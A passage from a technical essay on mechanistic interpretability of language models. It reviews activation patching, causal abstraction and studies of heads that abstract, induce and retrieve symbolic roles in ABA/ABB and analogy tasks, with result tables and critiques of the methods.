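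Patching can also provide evidence of necessity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching between a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, and a corrupted one, on which it can't. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The results can differ. For example, if a model has two heads that can each do the whole job, restoring either one may be enough, although neither is necessary. The model can solve both prompts in the abstract pair, so patching between them instead tests whether it can take its rule from one prompt and its tokens from the other.

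### Measuring with logits or probabilities

The same shift in logits can change the probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose "ks" and "ixe" are the only plausible answers. Raising the logit lead of "ixe" over "ks" from −4 to −3.5 raises its probability from 1.8% to 2.9%. An equal increase from −0.25 to 0.25 raises its probability from 44% to 56%. An experimenter who used probabilities would call the head patched in the second case about eleven times as important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because the effects of patches on logits mostly add up.

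Both the measure and the method of corrupting the prompt can affect where the important computation seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested this on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, by patching MLP layers while the model recalled facts. Earlier work had stressed the last token of the subject, such as the end of a landmark's name, so the paper used a ratio to measure how strongly effects concentrate on that token. Replacing the subject with another one gave a ratio of 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with the logit difference. Adding random noise to the subject instead gave 1.74 and 0.77. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer, since a probability already close to zero has little room to fall.

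The logit difference also has a weakness, because it combines two changes in one number. Suppose the patch leaves "ixe" at 8 and lowers "ks" from 12 to 7. The score is again (8 − 7) − (8 − 12) = 5, as in the earlier example. But here the patch has only damaged the model's ability to answer "ks", and a third token with a logit of 9 would now rank above both. To distinguish redirecting the model from damaging it, the experimenter has to look at the two logits separately or check which token has the highest logit.

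### Heads that compensate

An ablation can also make a head look unimportant even though it does a job in every normal run. In a 2023 study cited by Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one component of a large language model, later components that normally contribute little became active and made up for part of the loss. Patching may have the same problem, because backup components could also respond to the changed value.

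Backups can hide a head's importance, but they can't easily make a head seem important when it isn't. If the model fails after an ablation, no backup made up for the loss, so this objection doesn't undermine the drop that Yang and colleagues found. It would have applied if their graphs had shown a flat line. A score near zero is also poor evidence that a head plays no part, because the head might share its work with others, or another head might take over when the patch changes its output.

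### Patching part of an activation

A head's output is a long vector that can carry several kinds of information at once, such as a token's role together with some trace of the token itself. Many researchers therefore patch only part of an activation. In the simplest case they choose one direction, a vector v of length 1, and change only how far the activation extends along it:

patched activation = a₁ + (v · a₂ − v · a₁) v

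Here a₁ is the original activation from c1 and a₂ is the activation from c2. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use the direction v.

An invented activation with only two numbers is enough to see why. Suppose the first number is −1 under c1 and 1 under c2, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is 0 under both prompts. Patching either number alone has no effect. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 in that direction, so the patched activation is

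(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which neither prompt would have produced. The patch can therefore change the output through a difference that the model doesn't otherwise use.

A researcher who searches for directions with a strong effect on the output is quite likely to find such a diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. It seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues think such diagonals are especially likely in MLP layers, because a large share of the directions in an MLP's hidden activations have no effect on its output. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of how the model used it, so they concluded that researchers can still use partial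 patches but need more evidence to support the results.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information. They say the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. The test compares a patch along v with a patch along only the part of v that affects the output of later weights, and v counts as illusory if the second patch has a much smaller effect. Their counterexample is a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is their weighted sum, with weights 0, 2 and 1. The third unit therefore carries the signal. Patching it to change x from 1 to 5 gives the correct output of 5, but patching along only the part of that direction that affects the output gives 1.8 by their calculation.

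The counterexample doesn't seem to work. The 1.8 comes from leaving the readable part at less than length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the readable part would widen the gap, but after rescaling, the patched hidden units are 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the same as before. Their more general point still holds. Real prompts produce only some of the mathematically possible activations, and there is no reason for the differences between them to avoid every direction that has no effect on later layers.

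Their criticism of the experiments is more convincing. In the MLP layers, at most 4.2% of answers changed as predicted, which they count as a failure to find anything. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using a single pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. A direction found that way may only make the model give the answer from the other prompt. Finding the direction on many examples and testing it on others would avoid this problem.

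Yang and colleagues' search for heads avoids most of this dispute because they patched each head's whole output, which the model had actually produced when it read c2. They did not choose a direction, which could have combined an unused difference with a dormant one. However, patching a whole output transfers everything the head carries, so the results depend heavily on the prompt pairs.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

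*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory of what researchers look for in such experiments. A researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables can be mapped to the network's internal states so that matching interventions have matching results. In the ABA task, the algorithm might have a variable for the role of the answer. If setting that variable to "second item" makes the algorithm output "ixe", then making the corresponding change inside the network should make the network output "ixe" too.

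Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search to find the map. The researcher decides how many dimensions the variable should take up, and gradient descent then learns a rotation of the activation space. The rotation is trained so that swapping those dimensions between two runs makes the network answer as the algorithm would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it does, and the 4.2% and 48% above are measurements of it.

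A rotation is a linear map, so it can't do much computation of its own. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof covers interventions with values that come from real inputs, as in patching, and it assumes that:

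- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input exactly;
- every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Intuitively, the result holds because, if a hidden state identifies the whole prompt, a complicated enough map can recover the prompt, compute any variable the researcher chooses, and produce a new hidden state that leads to the required output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

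Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, again on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights, and they also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the accuracy followed the model's performance during training much more closely, though it sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may itself have learned part of the task.

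The maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training, which makes these results less damaging. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. They suggest that generalisation should be central to such analyses. I think this answers much of the worry in practice, because testing on new names should distinguish a map that has found a variable from one that has memorised how particular names affect a particular network.

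Another reply is to allow only linear maps and defend this restriction with evidence. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which weakens this evidence. The restriction may also be too weak, since *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps still find spurious pathways, which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted maps, which only rotate the space, failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that required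 more flexibility.

Yang and colleagues found their heads without training a map. They assumed that a variable would show up in the complete outputs of individual heads. With that assumption they could miss a variable spread thinly over many heads, but there is little room for finding one that isn't there. Their prompts also draw new tokens at random, the kind of change on which the non-linear maps failed. Li and Webb go beyond plain patching by averaging activations over many prompts into a vector for each role and swapping one vector for the other. An average is still far less flexible than a trained map, and it has to work on whatever tokens the next prompt contains.

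## What did mediation find when models complete ABA and ABB patterns?

Yang and colleagues first patched whole layers of Llama-3.1 70B. With the abstract pair, which changes the rule but keeps the right answer, the effects were strongest in early layers at the third item of each solved example ("iac" and "ptest") and in middle layers at the final "^". With the token pair, which keeps the rule but changes the answer, the effects were strongest in late layers, also at the final "^". The team then patched heads one at a time and traced each effect to a small number of the model's 5,120 heads.

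This layout fits the three proposed stages of abstraction, induction and retrieval. But other computations could produce effects in the same places, so Yang and colleagues also measured where the heads attend and what information their queries, keys and values carry.

### From tokens to roles

The idea for symbol abstraction heads came from the Abstractor, a transformer variant that Altabaa and colleagues published in 2024. In an ordinary attention head, the value at a position depends on the token there. The Abstractor replaces these values with learned vectors that don't depend on the tokens. Its heads still compare tokens through queries and keys, but their output depends only on which tokens matched.

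Yang and colleagues hypothesise that some ordinary heads learn to work in almost the same way. In "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the query at the third item encodes the token "iac", which matches the key of the first item better than the key of "ilege". The value at the first item encodes only its position, so the head adds "first item" to the residual stream at the third item, without any information about "iac". In the ABB line "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", the query matches the key of the second item, so the head adds "second item". These two labels serve as the variables A and B.

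The attention patterns largely agree with this. Yang and colleagues averaged them over 1,378 correctly completed prompts for each rule, giving more weight to heads with higher mediation scores. The third item attended to the first in ABA lines and to the second in ABB lines, and this pattern was sharper in the second solved example than in the first. However, the colour scale of the plots runs only to about 0.2 out of a possible 1, which suggests that the predicted link takes up a fairly small part of these heads' attention.

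### Reading vectors by comparing them

An attention pattern shows where information comes from, but not what the information is. To identify it, Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. A single activation vector is hard to interpret, but the similarity between two vectors is easy to calculate. Researchers calculate it for every pair of prompts in a set, then correlate the results with the similarities that a hypothesis predicts.

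The set has to separate roles from tokens. Yang and colleagues made four prompts from each group of tokens:

| Rule in the solved examples | Last line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | ks ^ ixe ^ | ks |
| ABA | ixe ^ ks ^ | ixe |
| ABB | ixe ^ ks ^ | ks |
| ABB | ks ^ ixe ^ | ixe |

If a head encodes the predicted role at the final "^", its outputs should be similar for any two prompts that follow the same rule, even when their tokens are completely different. If it encodes the answer token instead, its outputs should be similar for the two prompts whose answer is "ks", even though those prompts follow different rules. With 40 groups of tokens and four prompts per group, there are 160 prompts and 12,720 pairs to compare.

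Yang and colleagues did this separately for queries, keys, values and outputs. A correlation of 1 means the measured similarities follow the prediction perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

| Head type | Vector | Fit with role | Fit with token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Query | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Symbol abstraction | Key | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Symbol abstraction | Value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
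| Symbol abstraction | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Value | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval | Key | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval | Value | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

For symbol abstraction heads, the values and outputs fit the hypothesis. The experimenters measured the values at the first two items of a line, where role and position match because the first item is always A and the second is always B. The fit of 0.67 with role is therefore what we would expect if the values carry an item's position.

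The keys fit the proposed mechanism less well. If the head compares tokens, its keys should carry tokens, but they match the role prediction much better than the token prediction. Yang and colleagues describe them as a mixture of the two. The mechanism could still work, because even a small token component could determine which of two items matches the query. The queries are also a mixture, and at the third item they already correlate somewhat with role, so some of these heads may be passing on a role that earlier heads computed.

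These correlations measure how well the role prediction matches the similarities between vectors, not how abstract a vector is. Even the highest, 0.69 for the outputs of symbolic induction heads, means that the role prediction accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The choice of heads also guarantees part of the result, because Yang and colleagues analysed only heads with significant mediation scores, and a head can't get such a score on the abstract pair unless its output differs between the two rules. The new finding is that this difference looks similar across groups of tokens.

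These prompts also can't distinguish an item's role from a label for the rule, because the correct answer is always the first item in ABA prompts and the second in ABB prompts.

### Predicting the next role

The hypothesis for the middle layers is based on ordinary induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues studied further in 2022. If a text contains "iac ilege" and later "iac" again, the query at the later "iac" encodes "iac" and matches the key at "ilege", which encodes the preceding token, also "iac". The value at "ilege" encodes "ilege", which the head then predicts.

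A symbolic induction head would do the same with roles. The simplest version replaces each token with its variable. At the final "^", the query would encode that the latest item was a B. The keys at "iac" and "ptest" in the solved lines would also encode that the preceding item was a B. The values there would encode A under the ABA rule and B under ABB, and the head would copy that role to the final position.

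But the match could also depend on position. The query might encode "the third item comes next", and the keys at "iac" and "ptest" might encode "third item". Yang and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart with ABA and ABB, because the third item always follows a B. They therefore switched to four-item rules, AABA, ABCB and ABCC, and compared the vectors at the third and fourth items.

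The third item follows an A in AABA but a B in ABCB and ABCC. If the keys encode the previous variable, the third item's key in AABA should differ from the one in ABCB and resemble the keys of other items that follow an A. If the keys encode position, all third items should have similar keys.

| Vector | Fit with previous variable | Fit with place in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.33 | 0.63 |
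| Key | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Place fits much better. It is also the more useful code, because in AABA an A follows the first A and a B follows the second, so the previous variable alone doesn't determine the next one. The heads seem to find the same place in earlier lines and copy the role that filled it. This is simpler than the phrase "induction over abstract variables" suggests, although what they copy does look like a role.

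The attention patterns also support this account. The heads attended from the final "^" to the third item of each solved example, more strongly in the second example than in the first. Their outputs also have the widest gap in the table above between the fit for role (0.69) and the fit for token (0.03).

### Fetching the token

In the last stage, the query at the final "^" should encode the predicted role, the keys at "ks" and "ixe" should encode the roles of those two items, and the values should encode the tokens themselves. Yang and colleagues call the heads that do this "retrieval heads", a name other papers use for heads that find facts in long prompts.

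The measurements fit this hypothesis better than the one about abstraction heads. The queries correlate with role and hardly at all with token, while the values correlate with token and hardly at all with role. Attention went from the final "^" to the first item of the unfinished line under ABA and to the second under ABB. So the heads appear to select a position by its role and then copy the token there. This is the study's best evidence for indirection, since it separates the pointer from the content.

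One step in this account is untested. To find "ks" by its role, the model must already have marked "ks" as an A. Abstraction heads can't do this in the way described above, because they work at the third item of a line and the last line doesn't have one yet. Yang and colleagues assume that this binding happens. The keys' fit of 0.50 with role is consistent with it, but a record that "ks" comes first in its line would produce the same figure. Neither prompt pair can distinguish the two explanations, because the first item of the last line is an A in every prompt and only the token changes.

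### How much of the token remains?

The outputs of abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads encode roles, but they also retain some information about the particular tokens. Two prompts with the same tokens gave somewhat more similar outputs than two prompts with different tokens, even when the rules differed.

Part of a vector might still represent the role in the same way for all tokens, though, because a vector can hold several things at once. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a decoder, a linear classifier, to predict from a head's output whether the role was A or B. They made 500 prompts for each rule, with no tokens in common, and used 200 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. On the new tokens, the decoder was right 98.63% of the time for abstraction heads and 98.10% for symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing.

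This is hard to explain if the heads represent roles differently for each token, because a decoder trained on some tokens would then have failed on others. However, all the tokens came from the same pool of English tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the test doesn't show what would happen with, say, numerals or Chinese characters. And because the rule determines the role, the decoder may have learned a label for the rule instead of the role.

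A decoder also can't show whether the model uses the information the decoder finds, but the mediation scores show that the same heads affect the answer. The model's mistakes provide some further evidence. For symbolic induction heads, the average fit with role was 0.63 when the model answered correctly and 0.49 when it didn't. For abstraction heads, the figures were 0.52 and 0.47. Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is small, so poor abstraction at the third item probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

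Yang and colleagues calculated separate mediation scores for the ABA and ABB rules. If role heads are general-purpose and handle A and B alike, a head that matters for one rule should matter about as much for the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for retrieval heads, but only 0.54 for symbolic induction heads and 0.49 for abstraction heads. Noise must lower these correlations somewhat, since most heads have scores near zero, but some heads may also specialise in one rule.

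### Are the heads sufficient and necessary?

Yang and colleagues conclude that all three types of head are "both sufficient and necessary" for the task. They base sufficiency on the mediation scores and necessity on the ablations.

With two solved examples, the highest scores for single heads in Llama-3.1 70B are about 0.5 for abstraction heads, 1 for symbolic induction heads and 1.2 for retrieval heads. We can work out roughly how large a score would have to be to change an answer. According to Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Yang and colleagues kept only prompt pairs for which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.9. No other token can then have a probability above 0.1, so the right answer leads by at least

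ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 logits

An average shift of 0.5 or 1.2 is too small to overcome this lead. Even patching everything a layer adds at one position had an effect of only about 1.5 with the abstract pair. With the token pair, the effect reached about 5, which is enough. The scores therefore don't show that patching abstraction heads or symbolic induction heads changes the model's answer.

The obvious next step is to patch all the heads of one type together and count the answers. Wessel, an independent researcher, did this in three smaller models. The activations came from prompts with ten solved examples, and Wessel inserted them into prompts that followed the same rule but had only one example, which the models often got wrong. The results for ABA, as the share of right answers in 200 prompts, were:

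| Model | No patch | Abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

The figures for the symbolic induction heads come from prompts that shared no tokens. The heads had no useful token to carry, so they must have carried something about the rule. Abstraction heads had a clear effect in two of the models, but the three-point gain in Gemma could easily be chance.

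In that experiment, the patch reinforced a rule that was already in the prompt. Wessel also tried prompts with no solved examples, just two tokens and their separators. Without patching, Gemma completed these prompts with the first token 1% of the time and with the second 7.5% of the time. When Wessel patched in activations from an ABA prompt at 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, the rate for the first token rose to 56%. Activations from an ABB prompt raised the rate for the second token to 72.5%. Patching random heads had no such effect.

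Some of this may come from retrieval heads carrying the answer over, because the prompts had the same two tokens in the last line. When Wessel patched only symbolic induction heads, from prompts with different tokens, the figures were 23% for ABA and 36.5% for ABB. These heads therefore seem partly sufficient as a group. They can impose a rule on a prompt that doesn't contain one, but they do so in a minority of cases.

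The claim that these heads are necessary is based on the cumulative ablations, whose results differed greatly from the controls for all three types of head. In the controls, Yang and colleagues disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, and had to disable nearly all the heads in the model before the probability of the right answer reached zero.

The random heads are the better comparison because some of the lowest-scoring heads have clearly negative scores, meaning that patching them moved the answer in the wrong direction. Those heads may normally make the right answer less likely, so disabling them could even help the model for a while.

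A more important question is how many heads must be disabled to lower the probability. In each of the 13 models, no more than about 35 heads of each type have significant scores, but the ablations continue through all 5,120. Yang and colleagues don't report how far the probability falls when only the significant heads are disabled, and this is hard to read from curves that span the whole model. They also don't specify whether disabling a head means setting its output to zero or to its average. The two methods can have different effects, because later layers may never otherwise receive an output of zero. The curves are good evidence that the high-scoring heads matter much more than others, but they don't establish that the model needs the particular set that mediation identified.

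### Ordinary induction heads

Symbolic induction heads might just be ordinary induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads may also match tokens that are similar rather than identical.

Yang and colleagues compared the two types of head across the whole model. They identified induction heads with a prompt of 50 random tokens, repeated once. During the repetition, an induction head attends from each token to the one that followed it the first time. The average strength of this attention is the head's prefix matching score. Across all heads, this score had a correlation of 0.11 with the symbolic induction score.

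They infer that disjoint sets of heads do the two jobs. This goes slightly beyond what the correlation shows, since a weak correlation across 5,120 heads is compatible with a few heads doing both. The correlation does rule out the two sets being simply the same, because a head's strength at repeating sequences of tokens barely predicts its role in the ABA task.

### Function vectors

The relation to function vectors is much closer. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that certain heads produce a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. A researcher averages each head's output at the last position over many such prompts, then adds the averages together. Adding the resulting vector to a different prompt tends to make the model give the opposite of the word there, even without examples.

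To find the heads that contribute to a function vector, researchers shuffle the answers in the solved examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output at the last position with its average from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Yang and colleagues calculated this score for every head, using 50 prompts for each rule, and repeated the analysis at the third item of each solved example.

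| | Abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score at the final "^" | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Function-vector score at the third items | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues call symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads "essentially the same set" because of the 0.86 correlation. (The first version of their paper, which used 20 mediation prompts rather than 200, reported 0.82, and 0.13 for ordinary induction heads.) They propose that abstraction heads compute a function vector for each solved example and that symbolic induction heads combine these vectors at the end of the prompt.

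Part of the high correlation comes from the method. Both scores measure how the answer changes when an experimenter replaces a head's output at the final "^" with an output that carries the rule. Any head that brings information about the rule to that position will score high on both, whether that information is a pointer or a label. The correlation is good evidence that two lines of research have found the same heads, but it doesn't show which of them described those heads correctly. Yang and colleagues take it to mean that function vectors can implement symbolic computation, but a sceptic could argue from the same correlation that symbolic induction heads only encode which task the prompt contains.

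To test the connection, Wessel built a function vector for each rule from all 29 significant heads in Gemma 2-2B and added it at layer 12, at the end of prompts without solved examples. Wessel then disabled the symbolic induction heads or the retrieval heads at that position.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
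| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector fully replaces the symbolic induction heads for ABB and most of their contribution for ABA, but it can't replace the retrieval heads. The three-stage account predicts this. The vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't contain the right token for a new prompt, and some later component has to fetch that token.

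Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 to achieve this. At its natural strength, it raised accuracy on ABA only from 1% to 2%, and at five times that strength, to 22%. A prompt with real examples may therefore give the model more than this vector does, for instance at the positions of the examples, which the vector doesn't affect.

### The other 12 models

Yang and colleagues repeated the mediation analysis on 12 more models, with ten solved examples in each prompt. All the models outside the GPT-2 family completed nearly every prompt correctly. These models also all had significant heads of all three types, in the same order from early to late layers.

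Single heads often had much larger effects in other models than in Llama-3.1 70B. With ten examples, the highest scores for symbolic induction and retrieval heads were both above 7 in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with about 1.2 and 1.8 in the 70B model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the highest score for a retrieval head fell from about 4 in the 7B model to 0.8 in the 72B model. Larger models seem to spread the computation over more heads, which would explain why the scores in the main experiment are so low.

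The stages are less separate than in the diagram. In Wessel's data for Llama 3.1-8B with ten examples, the strongest abstraction head is in layer 14, but the strongest symbolic induction head is in layer 13. The abstraction head therefore can't supply it with variables, though it can supply others in layer 15. In Qwen 3-4B, the strongest retrieval head with ten examples also has the third-highest score for symbolic induction. Yang and colleagues describe the three types as disjoint sets in Llama-3.1 70B, but at least one head in the Qwen model fits two of them.

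The four GPT-2 models, which have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, are the exception. They did badly on the task even with ten examples, and abstraction heads "rarely emerged" in them, according to Yang and colleagues' conference slides. The analysis found very few of these heads for ABA, all with small scores, and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues see this as further evidence that the mechanism and the ability go together, and they suggest that symbolic mechanisms may appear only with enough parameters or training data. All the failures come from a single, older family, so the comparison is weaker than one might expect from the number of models. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Gemma-2 2B is only slightly larger than the largest GPT-2 model and has all three types of head.

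The GPT-2 models are also hard to fit to the three-stage account, because they lack robust abstraction heads but have heads with high scores for the other two stages. Their best symbolic induction scores range from about 2.4 to 4.8, well above those in Llama-3.1 70B. If symbolic induction heads work on variables that abstraction heads supply, it isn't clear what they work on in GPT-2. Information about the rule might reach the final "^" another way, such as through the line breaks, where Yang and colleagues didn't patch single heads. Or many heads might each do too little of the abstraction to pass a strict significance test. In either case, a high score at the final "^" isn't enough to show that a head performs induction over variables.

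The first stage can also exist without the other two. Li and Webb found that small models trained from scratch developed abstraction heads but applied the rule by rotating the vector at the last position.

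## Do analogies between letters, words and stories use the same mechanism?

To complete an ABA line, a model only has to detect which tokens match and copy one of them. Most analogies also require knowledge from outside the prompt. If the examples pair each word with a synonym and the prompt ends with "lazy", the model has to produce a synonym that isn't in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues extended their mediation analysis of Llama-3.1 70B to two analogy tasks, letter strings and word pairs. They found significant heads of all three types in both tasks, in the same order from early to late layers as for ABA and ABB. They conclude that the model follows the same three-stage strategy in all three tasks, although some individual heads are specialised.

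### The same answer under two relations

The letter strings come in pairs of prompts:

```
successor                predecessor
[i j k] [i j l]          [j k l] [i k l]
[b c d] [b c e]          [c d e] [b d e]
[w x y] [                [x y z] [

answer: w x z]           answer: w y z]
```

The successor rule moves the last letter one step forward in the alphabet, so w x y becomes w x z. The predecessor rule moves the first letter one step back. The answer to the predecessor prompt also begins with w and ends with z, and these shared letters serve the same purpose as the shared answer "ks" in the ABA and ABB prompts. If a patch carries the predecessor rule into the successor prompt, the model should turn w x y into v x y instead. The experimenters measured the effect on only the first and third letters because the middle letters of the two answers differ. Llama-3.1 70B got all three letters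 right in 99.2% of successor problems and 82.0% of predecessor problems.

The word pairs work the same way:

```
synonym                  antonym
impoverished : poor      rich : poor
courageous : brave       fearful : brave
lazy :                   energetic :

answer: idle             answer: idle
```

GPT-4 generated the 46 sets of four words used in these prompts, such as lazy, idle, energetic and active, and the experimenters checked them. Since most words have several synonyms, they counted the model as correct if it preferred the expected answer to the word that the other relation would give. For "energetic" in the antonym prompt, the model had to prefer "idle" to "active". Guessing would score 50%, and the model scored 77.0% on synonyms and 88.4% on antonyms.

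### Same stages, different heads

Yang and colleagues then correlated the heads' mediation scores between the two relations in a task and between tasks. A high correlation means that mostly the same heads matter in both cases.

| Comparison | Abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
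| Synonym and antonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Identity rules and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Letter strings and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Identity rules and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The low correlations between tasks are evidence against a shared component that turns any kind of relation into variables. The tasks could still share a strategy, because different heads can carry out the same algorithm. Knowing which early heads matter for identity rules barely helps predict which ones matter for word pairs. Symbolic induction heads overlap most consistently between tasks, though only moderately.

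The order of the stages is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because almost any method of learning a task from examples has to read the examples, bring the result to the end of the prompt and then produce an answer. That would put the three kinds of head in early, middle and late layers even if the computation in each stage differed between tasks. First-stage effects are also very small for words. The best abstraction heads score about 0.06 for antonyms and 0.14 for synonyms, compared with about 0.5 for identity rules.

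The correlation of −0.63 could arise from heads that represent no relation and simply promote words resembling the last word in the prompt. If heads instead passed the relation to later layers, moving their output in either direction should change the answer as predicted, and the correlation should be positive. A head that promotes similar words would promote "active" after "energetic" and "idle" after "lazy". In both directions, the patch presumably counts as a success if "active" becomes more likely relative to "idle". Moving this head's output from the antonym prompt to the synonym prompt would promote "active" and give a positive score, while moving it the other way would promote "idle" and give a negative one. Enough heads with opposite scores in the two directions would make the correlation negative.

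Keeping the answer the same in both prompts also controls for less here than it did in the ABA task. In that task, the token the model fetches is the answer, so it is the same in both prompts. In the word task, the model has to fetch "lazy" in one prompt and "energetic" in the other. Patching "lazy" into the antonym prompt would lead the model to "active", the opposite of "lazy", which is also the answer that a change of relation predicts. The mediation scores for words may therefore include heads that carry the fetched word rather than the relation.

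Letter strings are less vulnerable to this, because fetching the wrong letter would not usually produce the predicted one. A smaller flaw is that the patch may carry over a letter along with the rule, because the experimenters tested the third letter of the answer by patching at the second, which is x in one prompt and y in the other. Li and Webb discounted one of their own results for this reason.

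The last stage changes too. On letter strings, Yang and colleagues found that mediation effects in the MLP layers occur mostly after the retrieval heads. They suggest that the model first retrieves the corresponding letter, such as y, and that later MLP layers turn it into z. If so, the model needs both a pointer to "the third letter" and an instruction to take one step forward.

### Concept vectors

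Yang and colleagues changed the words in their analogies but never the form of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested whether a model represents a relation in the same way when the form changes. They define a representation f as invariant if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every change t that preserves the concept in the prompt x, such as translating the examples into French.

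Researchers gave two Llama-3.1 models examples of antonyms and of categories (table → furniture) in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They first looked at function vectors, which are built from the outputs of attention heads chosen by patching. The vectors for antonyms were similar in English and French, but the vectors from multiple-choice prompts clustered separately, and within that cluster antonyms and categories looked alike.

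To check whether they had chosen the heads on too narrow a set of prompts, the experimenters repeated the search with antonyms in all three formats, and 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

They therefore used representational similarity analysis instead, choosing heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept. They call the summed output of the best three heads a concept vector. For prompts about the same concept, the average similarity of these vectors was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

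Selection partly explains those figures, since the experimenters picked the three heads for having this property. Adding the vectors to another prompt is a better test. Opiełka and colleagues mixed two tasks in one list of examples, so that "indoor" led to "outdoor" but "noise" led to "bruit", its French translation. The list ended with a new word to which either task could apply. Concept vectors taken from French or multiple-choice antonyms pushed the model towards an antonym more reliably than function vectors from the same formats did. However, the concept vectors had to be scaled up to ten times their natural size, and they had much less effect on prompts without examples.

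Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, find the same division in several models. Function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when they come from prompts in different formats. They steer a model best on prompts in their original format, while concept vectors transfer better to other formats.

This matters for the claim about symbols because symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are largely the same heads in Llama-3.1 70B. With word relations, the heads that most affect the answer seem to carry the concept mixed with the format, while other heads carry something closer to the concept alone. The mixture makes sense because a multiple-choice answer is a letter and an open-ended answer is a word, so the instructions for producing them must differ. It does not show that function vectors contain only surface statistics. But a representation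 can stay the same across new tokens, as Yang and colleagues showed for identity rules, and still change when the question's format changes.

Concept vectors sometimes represented the correct concept even when the model's answer was wrong. Opiełka and colleagues compare them to feature detectors, which respond to the concept whether or not later layers use it.

### No general "next"

Opiełka and colleagues did not find concept vectors for "previous" and "next". One set of prompts used familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday, a → b, seven → eight). The others used a row of items with a star in it:

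```
. a c . * b . d
```

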